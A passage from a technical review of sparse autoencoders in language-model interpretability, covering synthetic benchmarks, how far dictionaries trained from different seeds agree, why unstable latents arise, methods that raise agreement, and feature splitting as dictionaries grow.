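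The setup is close to a known limit. According to a rule from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse codes when the dictionary is known, recovery needs about C × k × ln(m/k) dimensions. Hillar and Sommer give this rule with an unspecified constant C. If C is 1, 20 active features out of 3,200 need 20 × ln(160), or about 101.5 dimensions, and the data have 100. The exact threshold depends on C, but the count is useful for comparing experiments:

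| Setting | Dimensions | Features | Active | k × ln(m/k) | Ratio to dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test of Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 101.5 | 1.02 |
| Simulation of Chen and colleagues | 48 | 256 | 3 | 13 | 0.28 |
| An SAE of Korznikov and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 73,728 latents | 160 latents | 981 | 0.43 |

The last row uses the SAE's number of latents and L0 because the language model's true numbers are unknown. If the SAE's numbers are roughly right, the synthetic test is more crowded than the language model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, since real features are correlated. Correlation plausibly makes the test harder, but less crowding might make a realistic test easier.

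TopK's success shows that crowding is not the whole explanation. The data with equal frequencies contained enough information to identify nearly all the directions, and an ordinary SAE encoder with ordinary training could use it. The other three designs therefore failed at a task that was possible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit on the number of active latents per activation leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. This limit doesn't match the data, in which the number of active features varies across samples with a standard deviation of about 4.5, yet BatchTopK, which allows for such variation, did far worse.

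This failure could come from the loss function or from the optimization. To tell which, one could initialize a BatchTopK SAE with the dictionary that TopK found and compare its loss there with its loss at the solution it normally reaches. If the loss were lower at the TopK dictionary, the usual training would have stopped at a poor solution. If it were higher, the BatchTopK objective would favour the wrong directions.

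The long-tailed data provide clearer evidence that reconstruction barely distinguished a better dictionary from a worse one. TopK recovered about five times as many features as the other designs, yet all four had the same explained variance. This is partly because, under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the rarer half for less than 1%. An SAE can therefore have high explained variance and still miss a rare feature, such as one for deception.

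### Correlated and hierarchical features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger benchmark with features that depend on one another. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature can be active only when its more general parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. Features are also correlated across the whole set. The benchmark is much less crowded by the compressed-sensing count, with a ratio of 0.27.

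Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. They match each latent to its most similar true feature and check whether the two are active on the same samples. Their main score, F1, combines the share of the latent's activity that is correct with the share of the feature's activity that the latent detects, and a perfect score is 1. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes, which learn to detect each feature from labelled examples, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

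The clearest evidence that an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong directions comes from Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. This more powerful encoder had the highest explained variance of the five designs but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, it explained more variance but recovered the features less well. They conclude that the encoder reduces reconstruction error by using accidental overlaps between features.

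SAE researchers often explain failures on language models by suggesting that real features may not be linear directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made their features linear by construction, and every SAE design still fell short, so they attribute the problem to the SAEs and their training. But their SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, and an SAE that small can lower its error by merging correlated features into one latent, so some imperfection follows from the size alone. They accept this and argue that a good method should recover clean features even when the dictionary is too small.

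Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, scoring each by the mean maximum cosine similarity between true and learned directions. TopK again did best, scoring 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100, while the others scored between 0.31 and 0.50. Elsewhere, they call TopK's success an artifact of their simplified synthetic data, because it had no such advantage on a real language model. But its lead on SynthSAEBench suggests that the advantage does not depend on features being independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so their results neither confirm nor contradict this.

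Matryoshka SAEs came first in one study and last in the other. The two teams measured recovery and trained their SAEs differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a term to the Matryoshka loss to reduce dead latents. A ranking that reverses under such changes is weak evidence about which design to trust on a language model. The benchmark also cannot show how well any design works on a language model, since nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly its features are correlated.

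In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge at Conjecture found that SAEs trained on a small language model behaved differently from those trained on toy data. They had no true features to compare the language model's dictionaries against, so they proposed comparing separately trained dictionaries with each other. They reasoned that only one of the many possible dictionaries is correct, so two SAEs that had both found the true features would have to agree.

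## How far dictionaries trained from different seeds agree

Researchers make the comparison that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge proposed by training a second SAE from another seed, so that only the random starting weights differ. Published agreement ranges from under 2% to over 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in what teams counted as the same latent and which kind of SAE they trained.

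### Matching the latents

To compare two SAEs, researchers first have to decide which latent in one corresponds to which latent in the other, because latents have no natural order. Shuffling an SAE's latents, while keeping each one's encoder weights and decoder direction together, doesn't change the function the SAE computes, but latent 17 may become latent 9,204. Comparing the original and shuffled copies by latent number would show almost no agreement.

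Mean maximum cosine similarity uses nearest-neighbour matching, which lets several latents share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Suppose latents A1 and A2 in one dictionary have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1 in another, and 0.3 and 0.1 with B2. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with B1, for an average of 0.85. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because their total of 1.1 is higher than the alternative's 1.0, and the average falls to 0.55.

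On real SAEs, it makes little difference whether latents are matched by the Hungarian algorithm or by nearest neighbour. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbours. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got nearly the same set of matched latents with both rules.

The choice of vectors to compare matters more. Gerasimov and colleagues use only the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. They call a latent shared only if both runs pick the same counterpart and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in each.

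One-to-one matching also handles split latents badly. If one SAE has a single latent for dogs and the other has two, for dogs in fiction and dogs elsewhere, only one of the two can be matched to the single latent. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, propose a method that can divide a latent among several counterparts, with each latent weighted by its average squared activity. They also prove that, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active on the same input, or perpendicular directions and always be active together.

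### What a similarity of 0.7 shows

Most studies set the threshold for a match at a cosine similarity of 0.7, far above chance. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, the similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, so 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from zero. Searching a whole dictionary for the best match raises the similarity expected by chance, but only to about 0.14 for 16,384 random directions.

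Decoder directions might match more often than random directions would simply because they crowd into the same regions. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles within that dictionary but destroys its correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair of directions reached a similarity of 0.7.

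Still, two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so a match at the threshold is loose. Lim and colleagues therefore compared the latents' activity as well. For latents with a match in every other run, the median correlation between a latent's activity and its match's was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also compared descriptions of paired latents, asking a language model to rate their similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the differences are large. A similarity above 0.7 is usually a good sign that two latents respond to the same thing.

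### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. By the strict definition, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of latents that bore little resemblance to their assigned partners. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the shared portion fell to 30%.

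Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with a different seed, for nine in total. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), so some latents must be much more reproducible than others. The number of latents found in only one run fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would still have no counterpart even with more seeds.

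On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds fell with a larger dictionary or a higher k, the number of active latents per token, and rose with longer training. The overlap was fairly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity.

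Many of the latents without a counterpart still had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The latent it was matched with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters embedded in longer words. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many found only once also scored well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single run misses some interpretable latents. The scores are evidence that not every unshared latent is noise, but they don't establish that the model itself uses the latents a run misses.

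### How often each latent comes back

With enough seeds, researchers can measure reproducibility for each latent. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They took one SAE as a reference and counted, for each of its latents, how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's direction. The latent's reappearance probability is this count divided by 95, so a latent that has a match in 76 of them has a probability of 0.8.

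The mean probability of a match was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). They found that 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Stable latents had higher detection scores than unstable ones and contributed much more to the reconstruction.

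Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Stopping training too early therefore explains only part of the seed dependence in this setting.

The shares of stable and unstable latents also varied widely between models and layers. With 16,384 latents, 22% were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10. At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, only 0.5% were unstable and 68% were stable. The effect of dictionary size was less regular than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

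### Why the shares differ so much

The mean reappearance probability of 75% is much higher than the overlap of 30 to 42%, but the two studies measured different things. The 42% is the share of latents whose encoder weights and decoder direction both match, while the 75% does not depend on the encoder. The encoder test is hard to pass because a latent's encoder weights have to separate its direction from all the overlapping ones. The weights therefore depend on the rest of the dictionary, and could differ between runs even where the decoder direction is the same.

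Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied a loose and a strict definition of agreement to the same SAEs. In one test on images of handwritten digits, 48% of latents met the loose definition, a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% also met the strict definition's encoder requirement. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, under 10% met the loose definition and under 2% met the strict one. The choice of definition can change the result by a factor of five or more.

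Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were also two to eight times as large as those in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, and were trained on the output of feedforward layers instead of the residual stream. Training length can't explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose used eight times as many training tokens on Pythia-160M, which should have increased the overlap. The published figures don't show how much of the gap each remaining difference accounts for.

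Even studies that use the same threshold on the same layer can disagree. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and counted a latent as stable if it had a decoder match in both of two other runs. At k = 64, 64% were stable. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layer and found decoder matches for under 10% of latents at values of k from 40 to 320. Training length is one possible reason for the difference. Among regularly active latents that matched in either both other runs or neither, Lim and colleagues found that the share matching in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after 1 billion. They also found that the stable share of all latents fell from 56% at k = 128 to 3.4% at k = 256. Most latents had died at k = 256, but only about 16% of the living ones were stable.

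Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an SAE can reach nearly its final reconstruction quality long before it learns its final latents, so reconstruction is a poor measure of agreement. They trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, strict one-to-one matches with the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, but the SAE trained on 5 million tokens already came close to the reference in loss recovered.

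Fully independent runs may agree less than most of these figures imply. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each used the same data order for all their runs. This isolates the effect of the starting weights, but Lim and colleagues acknowledge that it probably makes the latents easier to match. Two laboratories training SAEs on the same model would not normally use the same data order.

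### Stability by type of SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several SAE designs on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct activations at several values of k.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
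| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

L1 SAEs have almost no unstable latents, but they reconstruct less well than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity. Poorer reconstruction doesn't fully explain their stability, because the TopK SAE with k = 32 has about nine times as many unstable latents as the L1 SAE with an L0 of 91, even though their explained variance is almost the same. Better reconstruction also reduces stability less in some designs than in others. JumpReLU matches the best explained variance of TopK with a third as many unstable latents, though it needs slightly more active latents per token.

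This helps to explain why earlier studies were more optimistic. Paulo and Belrose note that previous work on GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents in common between seeds, but used smaller SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty. In one of these studies, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), the dictionaries started with 46,080 latents, and about 26,000 were still alive in the L1 SAE that the team analysed most closely. Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs were not much larger, with 32,768 latents, so the L1 penalty is probably the more important difference.

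Braun and colleagues also found that SAEs trained only to preserve the language model's output, and not to reconstruct its activations, learned quite different latents from different seeds. The agreement returned when they also trained the SAEs to keep the activations in later layers close to the originals.

A shared seed can make dictionaries look more alike than they otherwise would. Another team used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between adjacent layers in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and reported good results. Paulo and Belrose then learned from DeepMind's researchers that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed. They think the good matches probably depended on this, since SAEs with the same starting weights can keep some of their initial similarity through training.

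### Agreement as a goal

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should make agreement between runs a standard test of SAEs and prioritize it when improving them. If each run gives different latents, other teams can't easily replicate a finding about a particular latent, and researchers have to describe the latents again for every new SAE. Agreement also matters when a company publishes descriptions of latents from private data, because outsiders can't check the descriptions against that data. They also point out that anyone who hopes for canonical units already assumes that separate runs will find the same ones.

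One proposed score for agreement between two dictionaries matches their latents one-to-one and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the matched decoder directions. A TopK SAE with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached 0.80, which the paper proposing the score takes as evidence that high agreement is achievable. Agreement was much lower for rare latents than for common ones. Latents active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens averaged 0.51, while the most active ones averaged 0.96.

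TopK and BatchTopK scored highest of the seven designs that Song and colleagues tested, but L1 SAEs were more stable in the studies by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. The results may differ partly because Song and colleagues averaged over whole dictionaries, and their L1 SAE had many rarely active latents, which match poorly. They also tuned each design to maximise the score. The evidence that one design is inherently more reproducible is therefore weaker than any single ranking suggests.

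Song and colleagues consider the objection that SAEs need only provide a useful description, so different runs need not agree. They accept that latents from a single run are good enough for exploration, but want stronger claims, such as those about causes or safety, to be backed by measured stability. This is reasonable for claims about a particular latent, but it is less clear that the average agreement score shows whether an SAE has found the true features, as they also propose. In one of their synthetic tests, SAEs with 160 latents recovered 80 known features with an average similarity of 0.95, yet scored only 0.77 for agreement with one another, because each run used its surplus latents differently.

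High agreement can also be uninformative. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives the same answer on every run, but that doesn't make its directions units of the model. A training method can also raise agreement by discarding latents. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to their TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that met the strict definition rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents stayed live. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would have learned similar ones.

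## Why seeds disagree and what the disagreement shows

A latent that appears in only one run may still have a direction that the model uses. That direction could be missing from other runs because training reaches different solutions, because the dictionary is too small to include every feature, or because several features share a subspace that SAEs can divide in many ways.

### How a real direction could fail to reappear

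Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local minima in the SAE's loss, although dictionaries at different minima might be expected to share more latents. If poor minima fully explained the disagreement, better training should lead different seeds to learn the same latents. Longer training does reduce the disagreement, but on GPT-2 the share of unstable latents levels off at about 8%. Either some runs stay stuck in poor minima, or quite different dictionaries are about equally good.

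The model may also have more valid directions than the dictionary has latents, so that each run learns only a sample of them. This would explain why many latents that appear in only one run still have good descriptions. Every run would learn the directions that greatly reduce the loss, then fill its remaining latents from a large pool of less useful ones. In the main GPT-2 experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, about 1,600 of the 16,384 latents were unstable. If each run filled those 1,600 places at random from equally useful candidates, a 5% chance of a candidate reappearing in another run would imply a pool of 1,600 / 0.05, or 32,000 directions. Larger dictionaries should then agree better across seeds, but the evidence is mixed. Enlarging the dictionary reduced instability at one layer of GPT-2 and greatly increased it at one layer of Pythia-160M.

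Finally, several features may lie in one small subspace. Suppose part of the activation always lies on a circle in some plane, with the points spread evenly around it. One dictionary covers the plane with decoder directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. To reconstruct the point at 30 degrees, the first dictionary uses activities of 1.15 at 0 degrees and 0.58 at 120, while the second uses 1.15 at 60 degrees and 0.58 at 300. Both reconstructions are exact, with two active latents and the same L1 penalty.

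The two dictionaries do equally well over the whole circle because one is the other rotated by 60 degrees. Yet no direction in the first has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the second. Someone comparing individual latents would therefore find nothing in common, even though the two dictionaries span the same plane.

### Twenty features in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the subspace explanation on synthetic activations with 32 dimensions and 100 known features. The directions of 80 features were spread over all the dimensions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, all with a strength of 1. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 spread-out features almost every time, with nearly perfect directions. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true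 directions poorly.

An activation contains 1.6 of the 20 features on average, and many combinations of directions sum to the same point in the plane. The spark condition of the uniqueness theorems fails because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Still, the latents for this group spanned subspaces that were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

Such a low rate probably has causes beyond the freedom to divide up a plane. Four directions spaced 90 degrees apart put every direction in the plane within 45 degrees of one of them, which is a cosine similarity of at least 0.707. If the SAEs had spread their latents around the plane, nearly all would have passed the usual threshold of 0.7. The latents must therefore have bunched together or pointed partly out of the plane.

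The 20 features were also still present in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues took the activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted what the stable latents had contributed. Each remainder was roughly one of the true features, and clustering the remainders into 20 groups gave much better directions than the SAE had learned. The method required knowing how many features to look for. In this example, then, one of the competing dictionaries was right, but its reconstruction score was no better, since an SAE retrained with the better directions did not explain more variance.

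### What unstable latents respond to in GPT-2

GPT-2's unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. But rarity alone doesn't make a latent unstable. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents without a counterpart were active more often than latents that all their SAEs shared.

Unstable latents tend to respond to punctuation, formatting and fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Stable latents respond to whole words, groups of synonyms and more general patterns, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. Among latents with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures are 4% and 32%. Given 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their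 descriptions alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the latents matter by masking some of them, setting their activity to zero before the decoder rebuilds the activation. Unstable latents are rarely active, so masking equal numbers would have made them look unimportant for that reason alone. The team therefore masked four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, choosing both at random. At the average frequencies, this removes about 1.6 times as many activity events from the unstable group (4 × 0.18 = 0.72, against 0.44), which slightly favours finding an effect from the unstable latents.

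Masking unstable latents barely reduced explained variance, and running GPT-2 on the resulting reconstructions raised its next-token loss only modestly. Masking stable latents did much more damage on both measures, even though far fewer were masked. Part of the difference may be that stable latents more often activate strongly.

The masking results show that unstable latents contribute little on average, but they don't show that these latents are artifacts, because a latent for a rare but important topic would also have little effect on ordinary text. Still, stable latents account for most of what the SAE captures. They were also much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match among the decoder directions of the next layer's SAE, so the patterns they represent seem to persist as GPT-2 processes a token.

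### The subspaces that recur

If unstable latents come from different ways of dividing the same region, that region should stay the same across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues measured its size by effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions fills. Effective rank is highest when the directions spread evenly over all dimensions and lower when they concentrate in a few. In sets of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80 to 81% for stable latents.

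They also found the main dimensions of the unstable latents in one SAE. These dimensions accounted for the unstable latents in another SAE almost as well as for those in the first. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions had an F1 score of about 0.7 on both the seeds it was trained on and new ones.

This evidence rules out the idea that unstable latents point in arbitrary directions, but it is consistent with both the subspace explanation and the possibility that each dictionary is too small to hold every feature. The region has an effective size of about 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. If it held 32,000 distinct real directions, and each SAE picked 1,600 of them at random, the latents would also differ between seeds while spanning the same region. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to determine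 whether the directions from different runs are separate units or interchangeable ways of describing the same activity.

Gerasimov and colleagues describe their results as evidence for one concrete mechanism, and say the results don't prove that it produces every unstable latent in a real model. The sizes of the stable and unstable groups also depend on the chosen thresholds, although the main trends held when the researchers varied them.

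### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts, such as temperature or colour, vary continuously, and a model may represent them by a curve or surface instead of a set of separate directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call these shapes manifolds and find several in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape itself.

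An SAE can represent a manifold with a few latents that together span its whole subspace and are active at every point on it. Bhalla and colleagues call this "capture". The SAE can also tile the manifold, with each latent covering one stretch. They call tiling "shattering" if different stretches activate almost entirely different latents, and "dilution" if many redundant latents overlap. In a synthetic test with 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, capture was best with about four active latents per activation. Fewer active latents led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

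SAEs on Llama were in the dilution regime. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs with sparsity levels from 64 to 256. As they included more latents, the reconstruction of a typical manifold kept improving until there were many more latents than dimensions in the manifold's subspace. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, which were active on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade.

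Bhalla and colleagues argue that many sets of directions can cover the same manifold, so different runs may produce "different but equally valid decompositions". They offer this as an explanation for earlier findings about seeds, but their own main experiments compare SAE designs and sparsity levels. How much runs can differ probably also depends on the concept. The seven days of the week form clusters on a circle, which are natural places for latents, whereas temperatures form a smooth range without clusters. If the explanation is right, latents for temperature should vary more between seeds than latents for days of the week.

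Bhalla and colleagues also found that they could group latents by manifold much better using co-activation than using the similarity of decoder directions. The evidence for shared subspaces in GPT-2 comes from decoder directions, so it can't show which unstable latents cover the same concept.

Low agreement can't show by itself that the dictionaries are equally valid, because two poor dictionaries would also disagree, as they did for the 20 features in a plane. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, nevertheless treats an average similarity of about 0.35 between matched latents as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions.

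### Methods that raise agreement

One way to get a more reproducible dictionary is to train several SAEs and keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from separate runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 most likely to reappear. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one trained from random weights for the same number of tokens.

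The pooled SAE had a higher automated interpretability score than an ordinary one (0.850 against 0.818) but did slightly worse at removing spurious correlations (0.258 against 0.269). The method's main drawback is that it needs several full training runs of 1 billion tokens each. It also discards any real feature that most runs miss. During the brief final training, some of the selected latents drifted toward less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues note that they haven't shown that a single run could be equally stable without worse reconstruction. When they changed the loss to give more weight to directions with little variance, instability fell, but explained variance also fell substantially.

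Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep all the latents instead. Their first method, naive bagging, averages the reconstructions of SAEs trained with different seeds, which is equivalent to joining their dictionaries. Their second, boosting, trains each new SAE to reconstruct the error left by the earlier ones. On Gemma 2 2B, ensembles of eight SAEs scored 0.63 for stability with bagging and 0.58 with boosting, compared with 0.27 for a single SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble.

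Much of this gain may come from having more SAEs to match against. The score takes each latent's best match across four other runs. When every run is a bagged ensemble of eight SAEs, that match can come from any of 32 SAEs instead of four. If a latent had an independent 5% chance of a match in each SAE, its chance of at least one match would rise from 19% to 81% without any change in the latent.

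Ensembles also require more training and have more active latents per token, and bagging produces duplicate latents. Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a profession classifier by deleting the 20 latents most associated with gender. Bagging did worse than the single large SAE for all four pairs of professions, possibly because the bagged ensemble had more than 20 similar latents for gender.

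Archetypal SAEs restrict where the decoder directions can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, first sort the activations of an image model into 32,000 clusters and find the centre of each. Every decoder direction must then be a weighted average of these centres, with no negative weights. A relaxed version also allows small deviations. The team compared several methods on the image model DINOv2, using dictionaries of 2,000 latents:

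| Method | Explained variance | Agreement across seeds | Stable rank | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 | 86.8 | 0.838 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 141.6 | 0.728 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 5.9 | 0.973 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 6.7 | 0.999 |

Agreement is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching. Stable rank is another measure of how many dimensions the directions fill, and coherence is the similarity between the closest directions in one dictionary. The relaxed archetypal SAE is far more consistent than the TopK SAE and reconstructs almost equally well, but its directions fill far fewer dimensions, and some are nearly duplicates. The method also requires clustering the whole dataset, and it may not transfer easily to language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from it on text.

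A fourth approach gives the latents a fixed order. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) train an SAE to reconstruct activations from only its first latent, from its first two, and so on, so that the earliest latents have to be the most useful. They prove that, under ideal conditions, the lowest loss recovers the true features in order of frequency. However, the proof assumes the spark condition, which already makes the features unique, so the new loss adds only their order. The matching methods used to compare seeds ignore that order.

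Ordering may still help training in practice. In a synthetic test with 100 features in 80 dimensions, the similarity between learned and true directions rose from 0.48 for a TopK SAE to 0.81 for the ordered one. On Gemma 2 2B, the benefit was limited to the early latents. Across all 4,096 latents, ordered SAEs agreed less than Matryoshka SAEs and had slightly worse reconstruction. Ordered SAEs also take more computation to train. Wang and colleagues warn that if the imposed order is wrong, their method can suppress equally valid alternatives.

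### When enforced agreement is evidence

Agreement between runs reflects both the activations and whatever the runs have in common by design, and the score doesn't separate the two.

Results from Wang and colleagues show how large the second part can be. They trained pairs of ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M, one on each of two different text collections. When both SAEs started from the same seed, they reached a stability of about 0.8 and their latents were in almost the same order. The later latents probably hardly moved from their starting values, so much of the agreement was there before training.

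Archetypal SAEs raise a similar concern. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, each decoder direction starts at a cluster centre instead of a random point, so runs that use the same centres start from the same dictionary. Crowding the directions into a few dimensions also makes close matches easier to find. Convex NMF, an older dictionary learning method, had the highest agreement in the table but explained only 55.5% of the variance.

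Checks that don't depend on agreement are more informative, and Fel and colleagues ran two. The first compared decoder directions with the directions an image classifier uses to recognise its classes, which can be read from its weights. For the ConvNeXt model, with dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, the average best similarity was 0.17 for TopK SAEs and 0.56 for relaxed archetypal SAEs.

In the second, they made collages of four objects and tested whether a single latent could detect each object. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% with TopK SAEs to 95% with archetypal ones. This gain is larger than it looks, because always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of possible objects. These results are better evidence for the archetypal constraint than its consistency across seeds is. They may still be somewhat biased towards it, since images of the same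 kind tend to cluster, and a direction built from cluster centres is likely to detect them well.

Researchers seldom have known directions in a language model to compare latents with, but they can check whether matched latents have the same effect on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes removing a latent's contribution in one SAE, doing the same with its match from another seed, and comparing how the output changes. On DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the number of pairs with high cosine similarity, because two latents can point in similar directions but affect the output differently.

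## What changes when the dictionary grows

The extra latents in a larger SAE can represent patterns that a smaller SAE missed, which would mean that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They can also split one general latent into several specific ones, or represent a common combination of features with a single latent. Either of these makes it doubtful that the latents are atomic. Researchers have found examples of all three.

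### From one base64 latent to three

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for the same layer. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The middle one had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the largest had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

One of the three latents preferred letters in base64 strings, and another preferred digits. The third was harder to describe until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It was active on base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

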